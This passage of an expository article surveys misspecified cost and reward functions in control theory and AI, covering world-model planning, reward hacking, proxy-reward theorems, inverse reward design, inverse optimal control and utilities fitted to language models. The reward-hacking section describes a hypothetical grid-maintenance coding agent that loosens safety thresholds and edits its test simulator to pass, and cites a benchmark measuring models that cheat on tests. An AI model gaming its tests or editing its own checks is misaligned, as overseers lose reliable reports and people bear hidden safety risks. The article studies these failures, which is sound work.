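Mylonas and Spyropoulos compared the original and adapted costs on 50 cases with the same starts, goals and planner settings. The planner succeeded in 27 cases with the original cost and 49 with the adapted one. The gain was largest when the ball started in the opposite room, where successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. In a second maze, success rose from 82 to 96 per cent. When they moved the wall and doorway, the adapted cost ordered 86 per cent of pairs of positions correctly, compared with 72 per cent for the original.

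This is strong evidence that the cost was the main problem in the first maze, since nothing else changed. But both mazes are simple. The method also needs a signal of success and a way to start the agent near its goal, and both may be missing in a task such as assembling furniture with a robot.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that better prediction alone can't solve this problem, because accurate prediction doesn't determine which of two goals is closer in latent space. Suppose the current latent state differs from goal A by (1, 0) and from goal B by (0, 2), so A is closer. If we multiply the first coordinate of every latent state by 3 and adjust the world model to match, its predictions are as accurate as before, but the distance to A is now 3 and the distance to B is still 2, so B is closer.

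They replaced latent distance with an estimate of the number of steps to the goal, learned from recorded data with a form of temporal-difference learning. They tested it in a two-room task with two world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM, and several ways of searching for plans. The cross-entropy method repeatedly samples plans close to the best ones so far, and the path-integral method averages sampled plans, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. The table gives the success rates in their 100-step test.

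| Search method | LeWorldModel, latent distance | LeWorldModel, learned cost | PLDM, latent distance | PLDM, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 13% | 73% | 52% | 49% |
| path-integral | 20% | 68% | 33% | 53% |
| gradient | 24% | 68% | 42% | 53% |
| RP1, a trained planner | – | 99% | – | 94% |

The learned cost helped in five of the six direct comparisons and did slightly worse in the other, but it was not enough on its own. Sommer and Schilling's own planner, RP1, uses the same learned cost but has also learned how to improve a plan, including when not to follow the slope of the predicted cost. It tries nine plans in the world model for each decision, while the cross-entropy method tries 9,000. However, RP1 had one extra source of information, because Sommer and Schilling used real attempts at the task to choose which saved version of the planner to keep.

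Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, found a different weakness. The latent state may not contain enough detail. In a cube-stacking task, the robot's hand has to finish within 2 cm of its target, but when they estimated the hand's position from the latent state, the typical error was 3.2 cm. A planner that uses only the latent state can't reliably tell a successful plan from a near miss.

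One experiment left the planner's cost function unchanged but added a term to the world model's training that rewards it for encoding the quantities in the success test, such as the positions of the hand and the cube. On 2,000 matched trials per task, the success rate rose from 30.1 to 35.2 per cent for stacking, from 68.5 to 71.9 per cent for moving a cube, and from 91.5 to 95.0 per cent for pushing a T-shaped block.

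Training the model to encode only the hand's position cut the typical error in the stacking task from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm, but success improved only when the model also learned the cube's position. In a task with a coffee machine, learning the position of the coffee pod alone raised success by 3.9 points, while learning both positions made no significant difference. With another type of world model, learning only the cube's position lowered success in stacking by 7.7 points. Hara and Suzuki trained most of these models only once, so some of the differences may come from chance in training. Better information in the latent state is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner's distance will reflect it well.

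### Tuning the planner on measured performance

Engineers usually fit a model to data and then plan with it. Gros contrasts this with treating the whole planner as one adjustable function. The engineer tunes the planner's model, stage cost, terminal cost and constraints to reduce the cost that the real system incurs. This tuning can use Q-learning or Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one.

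A less accurate model can be better for planning. For the room that was equally likely to be 2 degrees too cold or 2 degrees too warm, the single prediction with the lowest mean squared error is no deviation, and an agent that plans with this prediction does nothing. Always predicting 2 degrees too cold doubles the mean squared error but leads the agent to heat, which cuts the expected cost from 10 to 2.

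Gros gives a condition under which a planner that predicts a single next state still acts optimally. The terminal cost must equal the optimal cost-to-go, with the appropriate discount. The optimal cost-to-go at the predicted next state must also differ from its expected value at the real next state by the same constant for every state and action. The running example with random disturbances meets this condition because the noise adds 1.618 to the expected cost whatever the agent does, but the cold room doesn't because heating changes how much the uncertainty adds.

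When the model is wrong, changing the planner's cost can compensate. Suppose the controller for the weak motor continues to assume that each action has its full effect, but the engineer can change the weight on u² in the cost it plans with. The engineer tries several weights and measures the real cost each time, always with the original formula x² + u². From x = 1, the results are:

| Weight on u² in the planner | Correction as a share of the error | Planner's predicted cost | Measured cost |
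|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.62 | 2.645 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.37 | 2.568 |
| 0.36 | 78% | 1.28 | 2.562 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 1.17 | 2.575 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 1.09 | 2.604 |

At a weight of 0.36, the planner acts exactly as it would with an accurate model of the weak motor, because the low weight on effort offsets its overestimate of the motor's strength. Performance has improved, but the predicted cost is now further from the measured cost than before. The two costs also use different weights, so the prediction no longer estimates the actual cost to the owner.

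If the trials are noisy, the selection effect returns. The lowest recorded cost is probably partly due to luck, so the engineer needs a fresh trial of that setting to find out how well it performs.

One weight is enough here because the policy is a single number. A system with many states may need many settings and many trials, some of which may be expensive or dangerous. In this example, measuring the motor's strength would have been easier than tuning the weight, since one action without noise reveals it. Tuning is more attractive when the errors are too complicated to model, as in a large building or a chemical plant.

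A tuned cost function also depends on the model error it corrects. Replacing the worn motor makes the model exactly right, but the controller with a weight of 0.36 then overcorrects. Its measured cost is 1.69, compared with 1.62 for the untuned controller.

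## When the agent's cost function differs from the designer's measure

An agent can predict its own costs perfectly and still perform badly by its designer's measure. Suppose the owner in the running example judges the controller by x² + u², but an engineer has set it to minimise x² + 10u². From x = 4, the controller predicts a total cost of 59.2 and incurs exactly that. The same actions cost 36.7 by the owner's formula, while the best controller for that formula would have cost 25.9. A more accurate model or a longer horizon wouldn't close this gap, because the controller already minimises its own cost function exactly.

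### Performance measure and utility function

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig distinguish an agent's performance measure from its utility function. The *performance measure* is external and scores the sequence of environment states that the agent's actions bring about. The *utility function* is inside the agent, and they describe it as "essentially an internalization of the performance measure". If the two agree, an agent that maximises its utility also does well by the external measure.

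The external measure has to score the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own work, since an agent that graded itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself. For an agent that learns, the standard should also be fixed and out of the agent's reach, so that it can't change the standard to fit its behaviour. Bowling and colleagues also allow for a designer who observes things that the agent can't.

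In Russell and Norvig's example, a designer scores a vacuum-cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it collects in a shift. The robot can raise this score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Suppose there is one dirty square and the shift lasts 100 steps. A robot that cleans the square and stops collects one load of dirt, while one that alternates between cleaning and dumping collects 50 loads but leaves the floor dirty half the time. If the designer instead awards a point for each step that ends with a clean square, the first robot gets 100 points and the second gets 50.

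They advise basing the measure on what one wants in the environment rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave. Even then, the measure may be incomplete. A robot that does a mediocre job all day can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically between long breaks, but the owner may well prefer one to the other.

### Missing integral action

A controller with *integral action* adds up past errors and keeps increasing its correction until the error is gone. According to Åström and Kumar, engineers have used it since about 1790, when the Périer brothers built it into a steam-engine governor. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design, which combines the linear-quadratic regulator with a Kalman filter, provides integral action only if the designer formulates the problem so that the optimal controller requires it.

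Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 11 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), slides from a Lund University course, uses an electric motor as an example. The cost is the squared position error plus the squared control signal. The controller that minimizes this cost resists slow disturbances poorly. With the gains on the slides, a constant load equal to one unit of control signal would hold the shaft about 3.5 units from its target.

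The repair adds a variable that accumulates the error over time and includes 0.01 times its square in the cost function. This variable stops changing only when the error is zero, so under a constant load the controller can settle only at the target. The gains on the two original state variables change by less than 4 per cent, and the new variable supplies the lasting correction.

The designer in the running example could also have handled the steady draught by leaving the cost function alone and modelling the disturbance, so the fault is partly in the model and partly in the cost function. But if there is no draught, adding the integral term can't improve the total of x² + u², because u = −0.618x is already optimal. The designer penalizes the controller for something that doesn't matter to the owner in order to get a property that the original formula left out.

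Such additions are part of the usual trial and error in choosing a quadratic cost. Automatic Control LTH gives the example of a servo with two masses joined by a spring, where the motor pushes the first mass and the designer cares about the second's position. With equal weights on squared position and squared force, the control signal was too aggressive. Multiplying the weight on force by 100 gave good speed but too little damping. Adding a small penalty on the second mass's speed improved the damping but made the control signal more aggressive again.

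An optimal controller can also be fragile. In an example by Doyle and Stein that the slides reproduce, the LQG controller has a *phase margin* (the extra phase lag the system can tolerate before becoming unstable) of only 14.8 degrees. Adding a large penalty on the squared output raises the margin to 30 degrees, but also raises the gain and amplifies more noise. The engineer penalizes the output more than it actually matters because the quadratic cost has no term for robustness.

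### Reward hacking

In these engineering cases, a person noticed what was wrong with the controller. The risk is greater when an agent searches for high scores on its own. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a loophole in the reward function to get a high score without achieving what the designer intended. The plain integrated error had such a loophole, because it favoured servos that never stopped swinging.

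*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Both parts of its reward improve, while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

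The grid is hypothetical, but Marklund and colleagues compare it to recent reports of coding agents that modified tests to improve their benchmark results. They cite *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini that measures how often language models exploit tests. It takes ordinary programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent can then pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats, whereas an ordinary benchmark would count those passes as successes.

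Marklund and colleagues accept that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless, and that designers can usually fix a loophole once they have found it. They are concerned about agents capable enough to find loopholes nobody has thought of.

### When a different reward is better

A mismatch between the two functions can also be deliberate. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, start from a score F for the agent's whole life, which they call fitness by analogy with evolution. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the reward function r for the agent to learn from that gives the highest expected F:

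r* = the r that maximises ⟨F(history of an agent that learns from r)⟩.

The average covers all the environments the agent may have to work in. A step-by-step version of F is always among the candidates for r, so the best reward function can't do worse than the designer's own measure used as the reward. The experiments test whether it does better.

In one experiment, a simulated bird searches for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm at the end of one corridor, and the bird sees it only when it is on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird learns a model from experience and plans with it at every step, but the model treats the bird's current observation as the complete state. It has no memory of which corridors the bird has just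 searched, and it predicts food in places where the bird once found some.

The researchers considered rewards with two terms. The first rewards the bird for eating. The second is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. This term is 0 if the bird repeats the action on the next step and 0.99 if it repeats the action after 100 steps. The researchers tested each reward on 200 random sequences of worms.

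| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| designer's own measure | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| none, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird usually gets stuck when its reward is the designer's measure, and it does far worse than if it moved at random. The best reward makes it search the corridors systematically. That reward can give nearly seven times as much for novelty as for a worm, although novelty has no value to the designer.

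Sorg and colleagues ran the same task for 200,000 steps and compared the bird with an agent that keeps track of where the worm might be. That agent ate a worm about every 9 steps, while the bird with the best reward function ate one about every 13. That function made up for much of the missing memory, but not all.

In another version, the bird can see the worm but plans only a limited number of steps ahead. The special reward helped at planning depths of one to seven, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. It made no difference at a depth of zero, where the bird acts at random, or at eight or more, where the designer's measure already produces the best behaviour. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward that differs from the designer's measure.

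The bonus for novelty differs from a *shaping reward*, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is optimal. The effect of a shaping reward fades as the agent learns, whereas this bird has to keep exploring all its life.

This is strong evidence that choosing actions and scoring the result can require different functions. But the designer still uses one measure to select the reward, so there is still a single criterion one level up. Selecting the reward can also take a lot of computation. In a related experiment with food hidden in boxes, Singh and colleagues simulated the agent's life under each of 54,000 reward functions. Some of these made the agent open boxes so often that it didn't take the time to eat. And a reward that suits a limited agent may not suit a more capable one. A bird that could remember where it had searched wouldn't need such a large bonus, and might neglect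 worms to collect it.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when an agent becomes very capable while its reward function stays imperfect. In their model, the designer's true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, where an outcome is a whole sequence of future observations. The agent receives a *proxy reward*, which only approximates the true one. It knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.

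Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from skilfully maximising a reward function that contains no information about the designer's preferences. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

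Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain for the agent to reach the threshold:

information in the proxy ≥ D/p.

Here each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the highest of these chances. D is the relative entropy, which Ortega and Braun used to compare controllers, between two biased coins. One coin lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the other with a probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is large if careless optimisation usually ends far below the threshold.

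A simplified case shows why D is divided by p. Suppose the outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and one outcome in 100 is acceptable. The agent will choose the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward, so an uninformative proxy leads to an acceptable outcome 1 per cent of the time. Raising this to 50 per cent takes at least 2.3 bits of information about the attainable group. The designer doesn't know which group that will be when writing the proxy, so the proxy needs this much information about each of the 1,000 groups, or at least 2,300 bits in total.

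With the same threshold and a p of one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. If the designer supplies fewer bits than this, the agent's expected true reward falls below the threshold. This holds on average, so the agent may still do well in some environments.

### Limited capability

A less capable agent can be both safe and useful with the same kind of proxy. Marklund and colleagues start with the policies that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the environment, all equally likely. The agent then maximises

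λ × (expected proxy reward) − (relative entropy from the starting distribution),

where λ sets the *optimisation pressure*. This is the formula that Ortega and Braun used for control, with λ in place of 1/α. They prove that however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ give an expected true reward above the contemporary value, provided that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

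Suppose there are 1,000 starting policies. Of these, 500 have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.8, and 499 have a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.4. The last policy exploits a loophole, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −1.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
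| 3 | 1.84 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 2.96 | −0.96 |

Light pressure mostly moves the agent from mediocre policies to good ones, but heavy pressure concentrates it on the loophole. The proxy reward rises with each row of the table, so an engineer who saw only the proxy would have no reason to stop at λ = 1. The theorem guarantees that a useful λ exists, but the improvement may be tiny, and finding the right value requires some measurement of the true reward.

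### The assumptions behind the theorem

The amount of information required depends heavily on how far preferences generalise. The main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad provides no information about the next. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome in full usually takes far more information than identifying an acceptable one. If one outcome in a million is acceptable, about 20 bits are enough to pick an acceptable outcome from a shared list.

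For D to reach a terabyte, acceptable outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. That is conceivable, since nearly all possible strings of observations are meaningless noise. But a short general rule could exclude most of the noise at once, and the independence assumption does not allow for such rules.

A second theorem relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into classes. Outcomes in the same class have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between classes. The formula is unchanged, except that p is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a class. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their argument holds for narrow classes but is doubtful for broad ones. A capable agent can nearly always find some way to keep the lights on, even if it can't produce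 a particular sequence of meter readings. If p for such a class were 0.9, the minimum in the earlier example would fall to 2.6 bits. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe proxy is impractical, though that doesn't mean anyone knows how to write one.

The proof also assumes that what the agent can attain is unrelated to what the designer wants. Existing buildings, laws and habits are evidence about both, so an agent that studies its environment could learn something about human preferences. Another assumption is that doing nothing is safer than competently pursuing the wrong goal. In the simplified case that Marklund and colleagues use to explain the theorem, they assume that the share of safe policies is higher than the share of safe outcomes. This is plausible for the robot that falls over, but less so for an untrained controller running a chemical plant.

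The most important assumption is that the designer fixes an objective over outcomes before the agent learns about the environment, and the agent then maximises it without limit. According to the paper's abstract, the results extend to any objective that current industrial methods produce. But the paper acknowledges in its conclusion that developers often stop training early and deploy a system whose parameters no longer change. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective when people use it. The paper leaves to future work whether it might behave as if it did.

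### Remedies for a misspecified cost

Designers can limit the agent's ability to exploit its objective. Language-model developers often do this by penalising a model for differing too much from how it was before reinforcement learning, or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. These methods also limit how useful the agent can become.

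A constraint can be more selective. The owner of the grid could deny the agent access to the safety thresholds and the simulator, which would also keep the standard outside the agent, as Russell and Norvig recommend. This works well against known loopholes, but the agent might still reduce the outage count in some other harmful way, and a list of prohibitions can't cover failures nobody has foreseen.

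Another approach is to evaluate actions directly, for example by training an agent to imitate people. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent, because its objective depends on the actions themselves. But people can demonstrate only what they know how to do. A reward for curing a disease could lead an agent to a treatment that no doctor has thought of, while a reward for acting like a doctor probably wouldn't. Russell and Norvig's advice to measure results is sound for a vacuum cleaner, whose owner can see its tricks, but riskier for an agent that can find strategies its designer wouldn't understand.

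The objective can be revised rather than fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest three sources of information for this: the designer's feedback on the agent's behaviour, the agent's questions about outcomes it is unsure of, and evidence in the environment. The vacuum cleaner's owner can notice the dumped dirt and change the reward within an evening, but with the grid, the first clear sign of trouble might be the blackout. Revision works best when mistakes are visible early and reversible, and when the agent gains nothing by influencing the person who revises its objective.

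An agent that is certain of its objective has no reason to ask about it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) instead has the agent treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer wrote the function with certain training situations in mind, so it may be a poor guide in others. The agent infers which true objectives could have led the designer to choose that function for those situations, then plans cautiously. The inference is approximate, but the paper's experiments suggest that this approach can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking.

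Suppose a delivery robot can cross a marsh or go around it, which takes 4 extra steps at a cost of 1 each. Its designer tested it only on grass and gravel and set no extra cost for marshes. A robot that takes its cost function literally crosses the marsh. But since the designer never tested it on a marsh, the missing cost is not evidence that crossing is acceptable. If the true extra cost of crossing is equally likely to be 0 or 6, the expected extra cost is 3. A robot that minimises expected cost still crosses, because 3 is less than 4, while one that guards against the worst case goes around, because 6 is more than 4.

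If asking the designer costs 0.5, a robot that asks has an expected total cost of 0.5 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2.5, lower than for either route without asking. As in dual control, minimising the expected total is enough to make gathering information worthwhile.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem still applies to a robot that maximises the average of several possible reward functions without learning more about the objective, because that average is itself a fixed reward function. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, the robot has to learn more about the objective or plan for something other than the average case. Its designer also has to include the right reward functions among the possibilities. A robot that is certain marshes are harmless will never ask about them, just as a dual controller that is certain of its motor's wiring never tests it.

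## Whether behaviour reveals a cost function

*Inverse Reward Design* infers an objective from a reward function that somebody wrote. It is harder to infer from behaviour alone which cost function, if any, an agent minimises. Control engineers took up this problem in the 1960s, and researchers have recently studied it in language models.

### Kalman's inverse problem

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started with an optimal policy and, in some simple cases, recovered the criterion functions that lead to it. Kalman gave the best-known treatment in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), where he looked for every quadratic performance index that a given linear control law minimises.

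Designers cared about the inverse problem because they often couldn't define "optimal" and chose their performance index by trial and error, as Obermayer and Muckler point out in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (1965), a report for NASA. In that case, an engineer may just as well start with a controller that works and find out what it optimises. Kalman also hoped to separate the control laws that are optimal in some sense from those that are not optimal in any sense.

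Kalman's condition applies to linear systems with one control variable and a controller that measures the whole state. A stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost function without negative weights only if feedback never amplifies the system's response to a steady oscillating disturbance, whatever its frequency. In symbols, |1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω, where L is the gain around the feedback loop. Under Kalman's assumptions, the converse also holds.

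For the servo that moves a unit mass, the condition reduces to a damping ratio z of at least 1/√2, or about 0.71. With a natural frequency of 1, the matching index is the integral of

e² + (4z² − 2)e′² + u².

At z = 1 the cost is e² + 2e′² + u², which sensibly penalises error, speed and force. At z = 0.5 it is e² − e′² + u², which would reward the servo for moving fast. Feedback with z = 0.5 also fails the shaking test, because it enlarges the movement by up to 15 per cent at some frequencies.

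Engineers had settled on a damping ratio of about 0.7 long before Kalman's result. Brockett (1977), in *Optimal Linear Systems*, recalls that the result attracted attention partly because it confirmed engineering practice to some extent. Brockett then allowed costs of higher degree, such as fourth powers. Linear control laws are seldom optimal for these costs, but the minimum damping ratio for the same servo falls to 0.58 with fourth powers and approaches 0.5 as the powers rise. Whether a servo with a damping ratio of 0.6 is optimal therefore depends on which costs the engineer permits.

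### The running example in reverse

In the running example, let the stage cost be qx² + u². Solving Bellman's equation backwards shows that the policy u = −kx is optimal for

q = k²/(1 − k),

provided that k is between 0 and 1. The policy u = −0.5x is therefore optimal for 0.5x² + u². It is also optimal for every positive multiple of that cost, such as x² + 2u², because the scale of a cost function is arbitrary. Behaviour can reveal how the agent trades error against effort, but not the size of the unit in which it counts them.

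The weight on error, q, rises steeply as the correction at each step approaches the whole error. Correcting 90 per cent of the error at each step requires q = 8.1, and correcting all of it is optimal only if the cost function gives effort no weight.

The policy u = −1.5x is also stable, though it overshoots, turning an error of 1 into −0.5, then 0.25 and so on. It can't be optimal for any cost of this form with positive weights, because a smaller correction would do as well with less effort. From x = 1, corrections of −0.5 and −1.5 leave errors of the same size, so the future cost is the same, but the smaller correction takes a third of the effort.

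Adding a cross term, a multiple of xu, changes the answer. With the stage cost

4.5x² + 4xu + u²,

the optimal policy is u = −1.5x and the cost-to-go is x². From x = 1, a correction of −1.5 now costs 4.5 − 6 + 2.25 = 0.75 on the first step and 0.25 afterwards. A correction of −0.5 costs 2.75 on the first step and the same 0.25 afterwards. The stage cost is never negative, because it equals (u + 2x)² + 0.5x². It penalises actions that differ from −2x, which is why the agent overshoots.

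### A cost for every policy

Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, prove that every linear policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some quadratic index with a cross term. If the index may also include rates of change of the control, the result extends to sufficiently smooth linear controllers with internal memory.

A simple recipe shows why such costs exist, and it isn't limited to linear systems. Choose any policy and any function V of the state, and set

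stage cost = V(x) − V(x′) + penalty,

where x′ is the next state and the penalty is zero if the agent follows the policy and positive otherwise. When the costs are added up, the V terms cancel except at the start and end. If V approaches zero along every path that the agent might take, all policies have the same total apart from the penalties, and the chosen policy is the only one that avoids them. With V = x² and a penalty of 2(u + 1.5x)², the recipe gives exactly 4.5x² + 4xu + u².

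The recipe works even with V = 0. For example, the cost (u − x)² makes u = x optimal, although this policy doubles the error at every step. Obermayer and Muckler had already warned that the right loss function could make any control system optimal, even an unstable one.

The triviality objection to explaining behaviour by a cost function is that every possible policy minimises some cost, so saying that an agent minimises one doesn't distinguish it from any other agent. The statement is informative only if someone restricts the permitted costs before looking at the behaviour. A cost that merely restates the policy doesn't explain it. Cross terms between the current error x and the action u are not always a sign of such a cost, since a designer who penalises the square of the next error, (x + u)², gets one automatically.

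Changing the system can distinguish between costs that fit the same behaviour equally well. With the normal motor, u = −0.5x is optimal for both 0.5x² + u² and (u + 0.5x)². If the motor loses half its strength and the agent knows it, the first cost makes u = −0.59x optimal, while the second still gives u = −0.5x.

Obermayer and Muckler used a restricted family of costs to analyse published models of human operators who used a hand control to cancel an error on a display. They calculated the weights on squared state variables for which each operator would be optimal. The weights varied widely. In all eight cases from one set of experiments, one of the three weights was negative, as if the operator wanted that variable to be far from zero.

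These results could mean that the operators weren't optimising, that they were minimising absolute error, or that they were responding to something missing from the published models. The calculation also ignored their reaction time. In one case, adding a moderate response to a missing variable removed the negative weight. A failed fit is evidence against the combination of a cost family, a model of the system and the assumption of optimal behaviour, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

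### Inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into artificial intelligence in 2000, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Given a model of the environment and an agent's policy, they characterised all the reward functions for which the policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell looked for a reward that made the agent's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This gives a definite answer, but the rule for choosing it comes from the researcher, not from the agent's behaviour.

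One observation of the heating agent may reveal little about its cost function. Suppose the agent spends €0.40 to heat in the cheap first hour and doesn't heat in the second. The observer knows the prices and the form of the cost function but not the weight on discomfort. Never heating would cause one degree of discomfort, so the observer learns only that the weight is at least €0.40 per degree. Observations at other prices would narrow this down. If the agent stops heating when the first-hour price rises above €0.25 per kWh, it pays up to €0.50 to avoid one degree of discomfort, so the weight is €0.50 per degree.

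How often an agent chooses each of two actions can reveal the size of its preference as well as its direction, but only if the assumption about how it makes mistakes is right. A common assumption is that the agent usually takes the lower-cost action but sometimes errs, and that the logarithm of the odds of taking the lower-cost action equals the difference in cost. Under this assumption, an agent that takes one action 73 per cent of the time assigns it a cost 1 unit lower than the other's, and 88 per cent means a difference of 2 units.

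Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that an agent's behaviour alone doesn't reveal its cost function. An agent that minimises a cost perfectly behaves exactly like one that tries to maximise the same cost and fails as badly as possible. They also proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably rule out such alternatives, so an observer needs some independent knowledge of what the agent is trying to do or how it goes wrong.

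### Utilities fitted to language models

Language models seem ideal subjects, because researchers can ask them thousands of questions and, in some cases, look inside them. They also illustrate the triviality objection. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this rule is mathematically identical to adding random noise to each token's utility and choosing the token with the highest result. Every such model therefore has a "utility function" for its answers to any single question, so the interesting question is whether the utilities stay consistent from one question to the next.

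Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B", and asked in both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean:

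P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)],

where μ is the mean utility, σ² its variance and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have mean utilities of 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose the first 84 per cent of the time.

This fit is not trivial, because the function has to predict choices across 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes from only two numbers per outcome. Mazeika and colleagues found that its accuracy on held-out pairs rose with the size of the language model. Preference cycles, which violate transitivity, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. In larger models, the utilities of gambles were also closer to the average utilities of their results, which the expected-utility axioms require them to equal. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the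 highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the fitted values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But they asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, not which people it would save if it could save only one group. They also derived the ratio from curves fitted to many separate answers, so it is weaker evidence about what the model would do in a real decision than about the answers it gave.

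Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a language model's choices follow a single ranking. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. If each item has one utility and the noise is the same for all items, a model that chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

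Mazeika and colleagues' function allows more noise for some outcomes than for others, so it could accommodate some of these violations, but it can't produce a cycle of majority choices. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

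A model that switches between consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. Suppose it answers each question using one of three rankings, chosen at random: A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. It will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, which in most cases predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking. For the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

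The mixtures don't prove that the models contain separate sets of values. Several models' answers about the populations of American cities also took more than one ranking to describe, presumably because the models were confused. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, and note that correlated noise could look similar.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks, and found a more orderly pattern. The models ranked the investments consistently, and all were averse to risk. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. A fitted utility may therefore predict which option a model ranks higher but give a poor estimate of how strongly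 the model prefers it.

Agents that act for people often have to estimate those people's preferences, which adds another source of error. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models' estimates are consistent with each other. If a model estimates that a person would pay €100 for a tent and €60 for a stove, it should also estimate that the person would pay €40 to swap the stove for the tent. Ford and colleagues conclude that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise such judgments.

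### From choices to other behaviour

A utility function that predicts answers to one kind of question might still fail to predict anything else. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices correctly. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. For half the texts, the model had ranked that outcome high, and for the other half, low.

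| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| high-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51% |
| strong request for effort against no such request | 77% |
| "world-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 41% |

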